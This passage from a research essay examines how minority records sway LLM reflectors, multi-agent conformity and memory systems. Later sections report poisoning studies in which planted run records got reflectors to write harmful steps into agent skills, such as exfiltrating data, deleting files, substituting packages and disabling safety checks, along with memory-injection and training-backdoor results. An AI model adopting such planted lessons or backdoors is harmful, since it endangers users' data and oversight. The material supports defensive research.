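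### Why a lesson might survive where an opinion doesn't

In the earlier example of thirty file edits, direct editing failed only on the three locked files where the agent tried it. "The agent edited thirty files and nearly all the edits succeeded" is a fair one-sentence summary. "Make a copy before editing a locked file" is a useful lesson from the same records. Neither sentence is a mistake, but the summary omits the locked files, which are the lesson's whole subject.

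The likely reason is that the two tasks have different purposes. An opinion summary reports what people mostly think, so a view held by 10% is a detail. A reflector selects what is worth remembering, and a rare failure with a clear remedy may be more useful to record than 24 routine successes. Space probably matters too, since a list can grow by a line while a paragraph usually has a fixed length.

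This explanation is a hypothesis. Peters and Chin-Yee showed that changing only the instruction can change how broad a conclusion is, but all three of their instructions asked for a summary. De and colleagues told GPT-4o to write specific questions that "exhaustively summarize" the originals, and its lists kept most sizeable groups. Trace2Skill's merged skills kept some rare themes. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they can't isolate the effect of the task because they come from different models, materials and measures.

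A direct test would give one model the same thirty runs and the same line limit, and change only whether it must summarize the runs or write lessons from them. If locked files appeared only in the lessons, the difference would be due to the instruction. If they appeared in both once the limit rose from one line to ten, the difference would be mostly due to the limit.

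## Minorities in groups of language models

Some systems, such as Trace2Skill and MADAM-RAG, divide the reading among several copies of a language model. If the copies receive one another's answers, one copy's answer may disagree with most of the others, or a few copies may never change their answers.

Researchers have studied such groups in two ways. In one, a single model sees the answers of several others before giving its own. In the other, many models try to agree on a name over repeated rounds, while a few of them always use a different one. One or two dissenters rarely sway the single model, but a committed 2% can convert a whole group in the naming task. Repetition and the models' own preferences explain much of the difference.

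### Six agents answer first

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted Asch's line test for language models. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Six other agents answer each question before the tested model does, and the researchers control those six answers. The conformity rate is the percentage of questions that the model gets right alone but wrong after seeing the others' answers.

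Three of the set-ups can mislead the model. In Wrong Guidance, the six agents all give the same wrong answer. In Trust, they answer several questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. In Doubt, they get the earlier questions wrong and the last one right, so the model makes a mistake if it rejects their last answer.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
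| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Llama3-70B rarely gave up a right answer because six agents contradicted it. It gave up right answers far more often when six agents with a bad record gave the same answer it would have given alone, so "conformity" is an odd name for this behavior.

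Weng and colleagues also varied how many of the six agents acted together. In the Doubt set-up, Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% with all six to 32.6% with three. The other three had been right on the earlier questions and were wrong on the last one. The fall therefore shows that the model's distrust weakened as fewer agents had a poor record, but it is little evidence of whether three agents can persuade a model of something false. Qwen2-72B's rate instead rose, from about 30% to about 40%, when one of the six agents acted differently from the rest.

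A reflector might make a similar mistake. If several runs in a batch contain wrong diagnoses, it may discount a sound diagnosis in a later run.

### Five opinions, read once

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to a reflector's task. One model reads five other agents' opinions in random order, each with an answer and a rationale, before deciding. The researchers told between zero and five of those agents to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the six models tested largely kept their accuracy with one or two such agents, but it fell sharply once there were three. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, began to fall with just one.

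The length of a wrong agent's argument mattered as well as the number of wrong agents. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell as a single wrong agent's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Wan and colleagues, however, found that extra information did not make a web page more convincing. The results may differ because Ko and colleagues' longer texts argued for the wrong answer throughout. One record with a long, well-argued diagnosis could therefore have more influence than we'd expect from its share of the batch.

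A minority can also be right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o the answers of four other agents and varied how many of the four were correct. Each condition used 250 questions.

| Correct answers among the four | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One correct answer against three wrong ones helped a little, but most of the improvement came when there were as many correct answers as wrong ones. In both experiments the model had to choose one answer, which a reflector doesn't have to do.

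### Second thoughts without disagreement

Models also change their answers even when they see no disagreement. Hao and colleagues measured how often, using five copies of GPT-4o and 1,040 exam-style questions on which the copies' first answers differed. Each copy answered again in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

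The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to another copy's answer after seeing the others' answers. Those 960 switches included 349 corrections, 295 new mistakes and 316 changes from one wrong answer to another. If the researchers had counted every change made after the copies saw the other answers, they would have reported 46.9% and attributed to the group many changes that the copies also made alone.

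Newer models differ widely in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. BenchForm doesn't control for this, so some of its measured conformity is probably instability.

Tests of reflectors need the same control. If a researcher adds three records about locked files to a batch and the reflector writes a different lesson, the new records may not be the cause, because the lesson might also have changed on a second run with the original batch. The researcher should therefore run the reflector several times on each version of the batch and check whether the lessons differ more between versions than between runs on the same version.

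### Whose answers they are

People conform more to their own group, and language models do too, though the effect is smaller. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had seven agents give the same wrong answer and counted how often a model dropped its own answer for theirs. Across 12 open-weight models and nine tasks, models switched an average of 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the seven agents shared the model's group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless labels had an effect. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

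An agent's records usually come from a single model, often the same one that reads them, so model family is the most relevant label. Models conformed to wrong answers from their own family 16.4% of the time, but the increase from 13.3% could be due to chance.

Soffer and colleagues then added one agent that gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiment, a single ally cut people's errors to a quarter. Among the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. If the majority shared the model's group and the ally didn't, conformity rose to 21.4%. In other studies they cite, a few correct answers reduced conformity on visual tasks, but a single correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions. So it is unclear whether one contrary record would protect a reflector from a mistaken majority.

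Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity to an unlabelled majority (to 6.7%) and removed most of the group effects. A reflector that reasons through its records before writing should be less prone to these effects.

A model that gives in to a group may still represent its original answer internally. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" After an agent had yielded to a unanimous group, they could still detect the country behind its original answer in the model's internal activity. This held in all four models, even when the agent's earlier answer was hidden. They also detected the country behind the group's answer, so the model may just be processing both answers. The result resembles the behavior of Asch's students, who often agreed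 aloud while privately disagreeing, but it isn't evidence that the model privately believes its first answer.

### How the naming game works

In the second kind of experiment there is no right answer, only a reward for agreeing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used groups of 24 agents in most of their tests. The game repeats these steps:

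1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of permitted names in random order, and a record of its last five interactions.
3. Each picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their memories, which drop the oldest entry when full.

The agents settled on one name even though the prompt doesn't tell them that they belong to a larger group. In three of the four models tested, they did so by about the fifteenth round, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents.

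The researchers tested how firmly a group holds a convention by starting with every agent using the same name, then adding committed agents that always used another. The rest of the group largely kept the original name when the share of committed agents was below a certain threshold, but the whole group switched when it was above.

That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The lowest was one agent among 48 copies of Llama-3-70B, and the highest was a majority, 16 of 24 copies of Llama-2-70b-Chat. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama-3 groups were larger and their agents remembered only three interactions. But the threshold also varied greatly within a single model. In groups of Llama-3.1-70B, agents abandoned one of the names even without any committed agents. Centola's threshold for people, about a quarter, is therefore a poor guide to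 groups of models.

### Why a preference moves the threshold

A committed minority wins most easily when it promotes a name the model is already biased towards. This bias may not appear until the model has a mixed history. With an empty memory, Llama-3.1-70B chose the names Q and M almost equally often (49% and 51%). But after two failed interactions in which it had used each name once and received each name once from a partner, it chose M either 55% or 85% of the time, depending on the order of the interactions.

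A few agents committed to M therefore only need to give other agents a mixed history, because the model's own preference for M then leads those agents to produce more M. Each new M enters a partner's memory and makes another M more likely. The same preference works against agents committed to Q, since the mixed histories they create tend to lead back to M.

A simplified agent shows how much difference a slight preference can make. Suppose an agent remembers the names its last five partners used, and uses the new name whenever at least k of them used it. Let p be the committed share of a large group, x the share of the other agents using the new name, and y the chance that a random partner uses it. The group settles where

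```
y = p + (1 − p)x
x = chance that at least k of 5 partners used the new name,
    if each does so with probability y
```

The new name takes over once p is so large that x = 1 is the only solution. Solving for the smallest such p gives these thresholds:

| Partners out of five needed for the new name | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 80% |

An agent with no preference would follow the majority of its five partners, so k would be 3. Lowering k to 2 cuts the threshold from 17% to 3%, and raising it to 4 increases the threshold to 40%. Real models' choices are partly random and also depend on the names they used before, but the example shows how small differences in behaviour could produce thresholds as far apart as 2% and 67%.

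Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured the asymmetry for four models and eleven pairs of words. They took each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory from an earlier study, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. The table gives the median share of committed agents needed to make a group abandon its word when any agent could meet any other. It omits cases in which the group did so without any committed agents.

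| Model | Towards the word the group favours | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 16.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4 | 26.2% | 28.8% |

The favoured word was harder to overturn in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. The effect was large for Llama and QwQ and slight for Phi.

### Group size, detours and hubs

In that table, "favoured" means favoured by the group, whose preference can differ from that of a model on its own. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (August 2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated the game in groups of different sizes, with no committed agents. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on the favoured word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. A word that gets an early lead by chance often wins in a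 small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so the group settles on the word it favours. For another pair, a lone Llama model preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

The threshold also depends on which other names are available. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, September 2026) measured it for every pair within sets of words. In groups of agents all running one DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the group were enough to replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible with a minority of any size. A group that resisted a direct change could sometimes reach the same word through an intermediate one, because each of the two steps was easy. However, fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct change.

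The threshold also depends on how connected the committed agents are. Passaro and colleagues placed their simulated agents on a network in which most had a few partners and some, the hubs, had many. The median threshold was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they occupied random positions, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. A committed agent at a hub takes part in more interactions, so it repeats its word more often.

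Good connections seem to matter less when the minority is willing to change. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents try to agree on red or blue. Each agent earned something if all 36 agreed, and slightly more if they agreed on its preferred colour. The five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue. Across six open models, 26 of 180 games ended in agreement, all on blue. In similar experiments with people, well-connected minorities often won.

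The newest model in that study, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, followed the majority of its neighbours more readily than most of the others and held out less often. When preferences were split evenly, it reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. The researchers didn't test it with a minority of five. A model that follows its neighbours this readily might ignore a small minority, or spread the minority's choice quickly once a few neighbours had adopted it.

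### A minority that wavers

In Moscovici's experiment with blue slides, a consistent minority had far more influence than an inconsistent one. No one appears to have run an equivalent experiment with language models, in which a minority of fixed size either keeps to one answer or switches between two. It is therefore unknown whether consistency itself gives a minority of models more influence.

The closest result comes from Flint and colleagues' simulations of indirect tipping, in which committed agents all changed from one word to another partway through. In one case, 14% of the group succeeded this way, while agents that used the final word throughout would have needed 17%. The timing rarely worked, and a late change could leave everyone using the intermediate word. But these agents always agreed with each other and changed only once, so they were much more consistent than people who give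 mixed answers at random.

BenchForm's Trust and Doubt set-ups also vary what agents do over time, by changing how often the agents are right across different questions. They don't test agents that contradict themselves on the same question.

### From committed agents to stored lessons

Over 30 rounds, a committed agent speaks about 60 times, and every agent it converts repeats its word to others. A record in a batch of thirty appears only once and can't change the other records. The reflector gets no reward for agreeing with them. A 2% threshold in the naming game therefore gives no reason to expect that one record in fifty will determine the lesson.

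A stored lesson is more like a committed agent than a record is. Once the reflector has written "enter totals as fixed numbers", the working agent may read it before every relevant task, and its later runs may add records that fit the rule. A rule that the working agent loads for every task resembles a committed agent at a hub, because it has more chances to influence the working agent than a rule retrieved only for locked files.

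Removing a committed minority does not always undo its influence. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found that a group's average behaviour moved back towards its original level after they removed or replaced the committed agents. In many of the naming games, however, the group still adopted the committed agents' word after those agents left partway through. Deleting a bad lesson may likewise fail to undo its influence if the agent has already stored many runs in which it followed that lesson.

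A similar detour could happen when a model merges lessons. The model might not replace "keep totals as formulas" with "enter totals as fixed numbers" in one step, but it might first change the rule to "use fixed numbers where formulas display badly" and later shorten that to "use fixed numbers". In ExpeL, a reworded rule keeps the weight of the old one, so the final version would look well supported. None of the naming-game studies tested this. A model could catch the change by comparing the new wording with the original runs.

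The effect of the model's own preference is the most likely to carry over, since it needs neither rewards nor repeated rounds. In the question-answering experiments, a lone document also had more influence when it supported the model's prior belief. The naming game also shows that a test without conflicting evidence can miss such a preference. A reflector might show no preference between two lessons when asked about them directly, yet choose the same one whenever its records are evenly divided. To detect this, a researcher could give it batches with equal support for both lessons, swap which lesson each set of runs supports, and check whether it still favours the same one.

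## A few matching false records among many true ones

The most direct way to test whether a small minority of records can steer a reflector is to mix a few matching false records into a batch of true ones and read the lesson it writes. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on SkillClaw and Trace2Skill in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. In their attack, PoisonedEvolution, an outsider adds a few records to a shared pool. The outsider can see the current skill but can't see the other records or change the reflector's instructions. The experiments vary how many records agree and how many others the reflector reads, so they are also useful for thinking about small minorities of genuine records.

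### Three planted records in thirty

In the main test, SkillClaw's reflector read 30 records of spreadsheet work and updated an existing spreadsheet skill. Twenty-seven came from real runs by the model GLM-5, and Chen and colleagues planted the other three. Each planted record described a normal task in which the agent also took a harmful step that seemed to help it succeed. The four harmful steps were sending sensitive data to an outside address, deleting the source files, getting software packages from a substitute source, and switching off safety checks. The addresses and files were harmless stand-ins, and no agent carried out the steps. The attack counted as successful in a trial if the updated skill contained new text describing the step and its target.

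The table shows the number of successes in 25 trials for each reflector and step.

| Reflector | Send data out | Delete sources | Substitute packages | Switch off checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 70 of 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21 | 23 | 18 | 25 | 87 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 94 of 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 95 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 of 100 |
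| Qwen3.5-122B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 of 100 |
| All six | 137 | 139 | 124 | 146 | 546 of 600 |

When false records made up 10% of the total, their lesson ended up in the skill 91% of the time. A third of the 54 trials where it didn't came from a single combination, GPT-5.4 and substitute packages. The same model wrote down the advice to switch off checks in 24 of 25 trials, so how often it adopted a false lesson depended heavily on the step. None of the six models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, which may behave differently.

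Chen and colleagues also had four reflectors write a new skill from scratch. The harmful step appeared in 490 of 600 trials (82%). The four reflectors differ from the full set of six, so this result doesn't show that an existing skill makes an agent more vulnerable.

On Trace2Skill the overall rate was lower, at 369 of 600 (61.5%). All 30 records there were of failed runs, and the three planted ones seemed to have failed because the agent left out the harmful step. Of the 150 trials for each step, the step entered the skill in 124 for deleting sources, 116 for substitute packages, 101 for sending data out and only 28 for switching off checks, which SkillClaw had accepted most readily. Chen and colleagues suggest that Trace2Skill's analysts look for a missing ability that would have rescued a failed task, and a disabled check rarely looks like one. A minority's influence on a reflector therefore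 depends partly on the kind of lesson the reflector is looking for.

### One record, two records, three

Chen and colleagues then took one reflector, which they describe as strong, and varied the number of planted records and the batch size.

| Planted records | Batch size | Share | Successful trials | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 | 9% to 39% |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 | 65% to 94% |
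| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 | 87% to 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 | 87% to 100% |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 | 70% to 96% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 | 0% to 43% |

The intervals assume independent trials, but the batches drew on the same 300 run logs, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

For this reflector and these records, the support model clearly predicts the results better than the share model does. One record in 30 and three records in 100 have almost the same share, so the share model predicts about equal success. But one record in 30 succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, while three in 100 succeeded in 22 of 25. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur about twice in a million experiments. When support stayed at three and the share fell from 30% to 3%, successes fell only from 25 to 22, a drop that could easily be chance.

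The support model also predicts a jump, and the success rate rose from 20% with one planted record to 84% with two. If each record had its own 20% chance of getting the step into the skill, two records would succeed 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²) and three 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), but the observed rates were 84% and 100%. Even if a lone record's true rate were 39%, the top of its interval, three separate chances would produce 25 successes in 25 trials only about once in 600 experiments, so the matching records reinforced one another. The improvement from two records to three is small enough to be chance.

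This doesn't prove that the reflector has a sharp threshold at two. In the experiments on people, influence grew roughly as the square root of the number of voices, so one, two and three voices would have influences of 1, 1.4 and 1.7. If a reflector wrote down a step only when the influence of the matching records passed 1.2, its output would change suddenly between one record and two, even though influence rises smoothly. Telling the two explanations apart would require a graded measure, such as how prominently the skill presents the step.

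We can't tell from the last row of the table whether a larger batch makes a lone record weaker. If a lone record's true rate were still 20% in a batch of 100, five trials would all fail about a third of the time.

A similar jump appears when models answer questions from retrieved documents. In *TRIS* (2026), a system with no defence retrieved 50 documents per question. One false document per question never produced the false answer, two produced it 47% of the time, and five produced it 66% of the time. In a smaller sample, six to twenty false documents produced it about half the time, with no upward trend. Most of the effect came with the second document, when false documents made up at most 4% of what the model read.

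### The same step, presented differently

Whether a step enters the skill depends on how the records present it, as well as on how much support it has. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a step to the reflector. When the records tied the step to the outcome of the task, it entered the skill in 25 of 25 trials. When the step was mentioned in only one place, with no link to the outcome, it entered the skill in 8 of 25. When pieces of the step were spread over several records, it did so in 11 of 25.

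The apparent reason for the step probably matters a lot, but the comparison also changes other things. The isolated version had less repetition, and the fragmented one didn't present the step as a whole. A cleaner test would put the complete step in all three records and remove only the link to the outcome.

Another comparison tested whether the reflector would adopt the step of sending data out. It did so in all 25 trials when the records described the step in terms specific to spreadsheet work, in 18 when they used general terms, and in none when the step appeared only in a side message outside the main task. Chen and colleagues note that the last version changed both the kind of message and its position. Even so, the result shows that a consistent minority of records can fail completely with a reflector that adopted the same lesson in every trial with the spreadsheet wording.

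Vividness alone doesn't explain the result either, because a single record that gave a clear reason for the step succeeded only a fifth of the time. This reflector seems to respond to repetition combined with an apparent cause. That resembles the earlier finding that models gave a forecasting tool's ready-made conclusion more weight than the data behind it.

A good reflector should look for causes, but a record can contain a causal claim that the run never demonstrated. A reflector with only the text can't distinguish that claim from a demonstrated one. It would need to rerun the task without the supposed cause, or find other runs that succeeded without it.

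### Twenty-seven records with nothing to say

In the main result, the 27 or 97 true records alongside the three false ones were ordinary spreadsheet runs, and most didn't mention the harmful step. Neutral records like these shouldn't reduce the lesson's weight, however many there are, so the reflector's insensitivity to batch size is partly correct.

As with the locked files, whether the true records contradict the lesson depends on how the lesson is worded. A run that succeeded without deleting its source files contradicts "spreadsheet tasks fail unless you delete the sources", but not "delete the sources when this particular obstacle comes up". The success measure counts either lesson as the planted step entering the skill, so the totals don't show how often the reflector generalized beyond the planted records.

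The reflector still gave the minority too much weight, for two reasons that have little to do with its share of the records. First, the three records had a single author, so their errors were perfectly correlated and the effective sample size was one. Second, the steps were dangerous. A mistaken rule about deleting files can destroy someone's work, while one about copying them wastes only a little time, so a deletion rule should require much stronger evidence. A reflector could recognize the danger from the text of the step without knowing who wrote the records.

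The experiment didn't test two conditions. One is a majority that contradicts the planted records, for example 27 runs that hit the same obstacle and got past it safely. The models that answered questions from conflicting documents usually sided with the majority, and a reflector might do so too. The other is a minority of the same size whose records contradict each other. Planting three records that proposed different remedies for one obstacle would show how much of the effect comes from consistency and how much from the presence of three unusual records. The fragmented version comes closest, but its pieces didn't conflict. So the prediction taken from Moscovici's slides, that a minority loses far more than its proportional influence when it is inconsistent, remains untested for reflectors.

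There are also reasons to expect lower rates in practice. The support test used one reflector, and GPT-5.4's total of 70 out of 100 shows that three records in 30 are not always enough. Chen and colleagues also switched off two optional checks in SkillClaw, one that judges the quality of each session and one that tests a new skill before release. It is unclear whether those checks would have helped, because they assess quality rather than who contributed a record, and a skill that sends data to a stranger can still produce a correct spreadsheet.

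Finally, Chen and colleagues measured whether the planted advice was written into skills, not whether agents later followed it. They also didn't show that the advice displaced anything useful. An agent using one of the poisoned skills fully solved 20% of 100 spreadsheet tasks, against 18% with no skill, but to measure displacement they would have had to compare that skill with one built from the true records alone.

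### A second team's attempts

In a preliminary study for *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) got a very different result. They tried PoisonedEvolution in nine cases on Trace2Skill and nine on AutoSkill, a system that builds skills from a user's conversations. None of the 18 cases put the complete target behaviour into a skill, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine of its cases.

Nine failures are a small sample, but at a success rate of 61.5%, the chance that all nine attempts would fail is only about 1 in 5,000. That chance rises to about 15% if the cases resembled the step of switching off checks, which succeeded on Trace2Skill only 19% of the time.

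Other differences may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, which was not among the six reflectors in the SkillClaw test. They wrote their own version of the attack and had little reason to optimize it, because they were introducing a rival method. They also required the complete behaviour, but that can't explain the Trace2Skill failures, because rejected cases left nothing to judge as complete or partial.

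The same attack often worked in the main tests. The target behaviours were shortcuts that work only in some cases, such as deciding that two sentences mean the same because they contain the same words. The attack success rate was the share of previously correct answers that changed to the wrong answer that the shortcut gives. The table gives the rates for PoisonedEvolution on Trace2Skill.

| Records, all planted | Logical inference | Paraphrases | Data-science code |
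|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 29.4% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 62.4% | 9.9% |
| 15 | 50.5% | 93.6% | 10.7% |

Every record the reflector read in these tests was planted, so they can't show that a minority prevails over a true majority, and the 93.6% result doesn't offset the nine failures. They do provide a second check on the share model, because the rates rose with the number of records even though the planted share was 100% in every row.

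Even when a lesson is often written into a skill, agents may not often follow it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, three planted records among 30 got their step into the skill in 91% of trials on SkillClaw and 61.5% on Trace2Skill. Here, five records with nothing to oppose them changed 4% to 29% of the relevant answers. The reflectors and tasks differ, so the gap doesn't directly measure how often agents ignore a lesson.

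The choice of model mattered as much as the number of records, so the threshold for one reflector is a poor guide to the threshold for another. When GPT-5.5 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of answers changed by 15 planted records fell from 93.6% to 3.8% for paraphrase and rose from 10.7% to 24.1% for coding.

### How retrieval enlarges a small share

In the cases so far, the reflector has read the whole batch. Many agents instead store a large number of records and retrieve a few for each new task. The effect of false records then depends on their share of the retrieved records, which can be much larger than their share of the stored ones.

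Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, compared the share of planted records in a data-analysis agent's memory with their share of the records it retrieved. The memory held 110 records of past work, including ten planted ones (9%) that recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation. For each request, the agent combined the three closest records by shared words with the three closest by meaning. Over 12 ordinary requests, it retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were planted.

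The four records retrieved for an average request included nearly two planted ones. If retrieval picked records at random, the four would include a planted one only about a third of the time. Retrieval selects records by their similarity to the request, and most of the 100 harmless records were about something else. Suppose only six records concern missing values and three of those are planted. A request about missing values then retrieves equal numbers of planted and harmless ones, whatever the other 104 records contain.

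The same process helps when the minority records are true. An agent about to edit a locked file should see the three runs on locked files, not a random sample of all thirty. Retrieval can correctly narrow the evidence to the relevant cases, but the agent can't tell from similarity whether a record is true or how many contrary records were not retrieved.

The 48% figure is specific to this small experiment. Srivastava and He wrote the requests themselves, and several covered the same subjects as the planted records. They acknowledge that larger and more varied tests are needed. They counted only retrieved records, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agent took the shortcuts.

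In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a single document or message that an agent read during one task, then gave the agent more tasks. They compared five memory systems, all of which save material after each session instead of waiting to compare several sessions, so one appearance was usually enough for the instruction to be stored. Some form of it entered memory in at least 98% of runs on four of the systems, and in 61% on the fifth, Mem0.

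Results after this point varied much more. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent, the systems retrieved the instruction for 33% to 90% of later tasks, and the agent followed it in 8% to 21% of all later tasks. When a system did retrieve the instruction, the agent followed it only 14% to 24% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also tested memories that already held about 50 harmless conversations. With these in memory, agents on every system retrieved the instruction less often and acted on it less often. On one system, Letta, retrieval fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and the agent never acted on the instruction. On each of the five systems, the agent acted on it in at most 5% of later tasks.

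Unrelated material weakened the planted instruction here, although it had done little to protect the reflector that read 100 records at once. This is probably because a retrieved list has only a few places, and an irrelevant record can take one without containing any contrary evidence. An agent that retrieves from memory may therefore behave, on average, as the share model predicts, even if it weighs what it reads according to the support model. A planted record can still have a large influence on the requests that match it.

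### Two hundred and fifty documents in a training set

Training experiments have also found that the number of planted examples can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden responses that appear only when the input contains a trigger phrase. In their main experiment, the hidden response was gibberish.

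Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered documents meant to create a backdoor at random through the training text. Larger models received more text. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If the share had decided the outcome, the largest models would have needed about twenty times as many planted documents as the smallest.

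Souly and colleagues also got similar results when they halved or doubled the smaller models' training text. This comparison kept model size fixed, which matters because larger models learn more from each example, and that might have offset their extra text. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of planted examples needed to make Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

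Silent evidence plausibly explains this too. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it adds almost no examples of the phrase followed by anything other than gibberish. However, further training on clean text did gradually weaken one of the backdoors.

Later work supports the figure of 250 for simple backdoors. *TARE* (2026) found that the effect levelled off at 250 documents in a model with 410 million parameters and was no stronger at 1,000. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models to secretly favour a particular party. The behaviour appeared at similar rates, between 55% and 65%, whether planted examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.1% of the fine-tuning data.

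More complicated behaviour takes more planted documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a specific harmful command when it met a rare string of characters. They pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on text that included the planted documents, then put it through the usual later stages of training on clean data. With 2,500 planted documents, ten times the earlier 250, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000, or 0.1% of the training text, it did so on 20.0% of prompts. Each result comes from one training run. Because the training set stayed the same size, the experiment can't show whether the number of planted documents or their share of the text made the difference, but it does show that 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour.

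In training, as with the reflector, stating explicitly what to do was far more effective than leaving the model to infer it. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, documents that stated the rule in prose led to the command on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for documents that showed examples of the rule in use.

The effect of planted text on a model's preferences seems to be more gradual. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted public comments favoured one of two named entities. A small model's preference for that entity rose by 3.0 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the training text, by 9.5 points at 0.01%, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. Ordinary text may well discuss both entities and so can counteract the comments, as contradicting records would in a reflector's batch. Further training to follow instructions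 removed more than half of the shift at the highest share, and larger models kept a smaller part of it.

We can't infer from these figures how many records a reflector needs. Training adjusts the weights slightly at each step, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of these steps on planted text. A reflector can copy a record's diagnosis into a skill after reading the record once, so two records may have an effect that takes hundreds of documents in training.

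## True experiences that are not typical

Accurate records can also mislead a reflector. In the accounting example, fixed numbers did solve the problem in three runs, but that doesn't justify always using them.

Three studies from 2026 deliberately produced mistakes of this kind. In two of them, most tests used batches made up entirely of unusual records, so those tests can't show how a minority of such records affects learning when other evidence is present. The third suggests that the choice of records can matter more than how the reflector weighs them.

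### Written too broadly or applied too broadly

*The Memory Trap* (2026) separates two mistakes by comparing the situations in which the history justifies a lesson, those the written lesson covers, and those in which the agent acts on it. The reflector has written the lesson too broadly if it covers situations in which the history doesn't justify it. The agent has applied the lesson too broadly if it acts on it outside its written scope.

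Suppose the client with the unusual viewer sends 15% of future workbooks. An agent that follows its notes exactly makes no mistakes if the note says "use fixed numbers for this client". If the note leaves out the client and says only "use fixed numbers", the same agent makes the wrong choice for the other 85%. The second mistake is to read the longer note and still use fixed numbers for everyone. When a memory holds raw records instead of lessons, only this second mistake is possible, because the records keep their original context.

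Reflectors write overly broad lessons even when there is no attacker. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an agent that had to go back before starting a new search. The stored lesson was to always go back from a results page.

### Adding a disaster to the record

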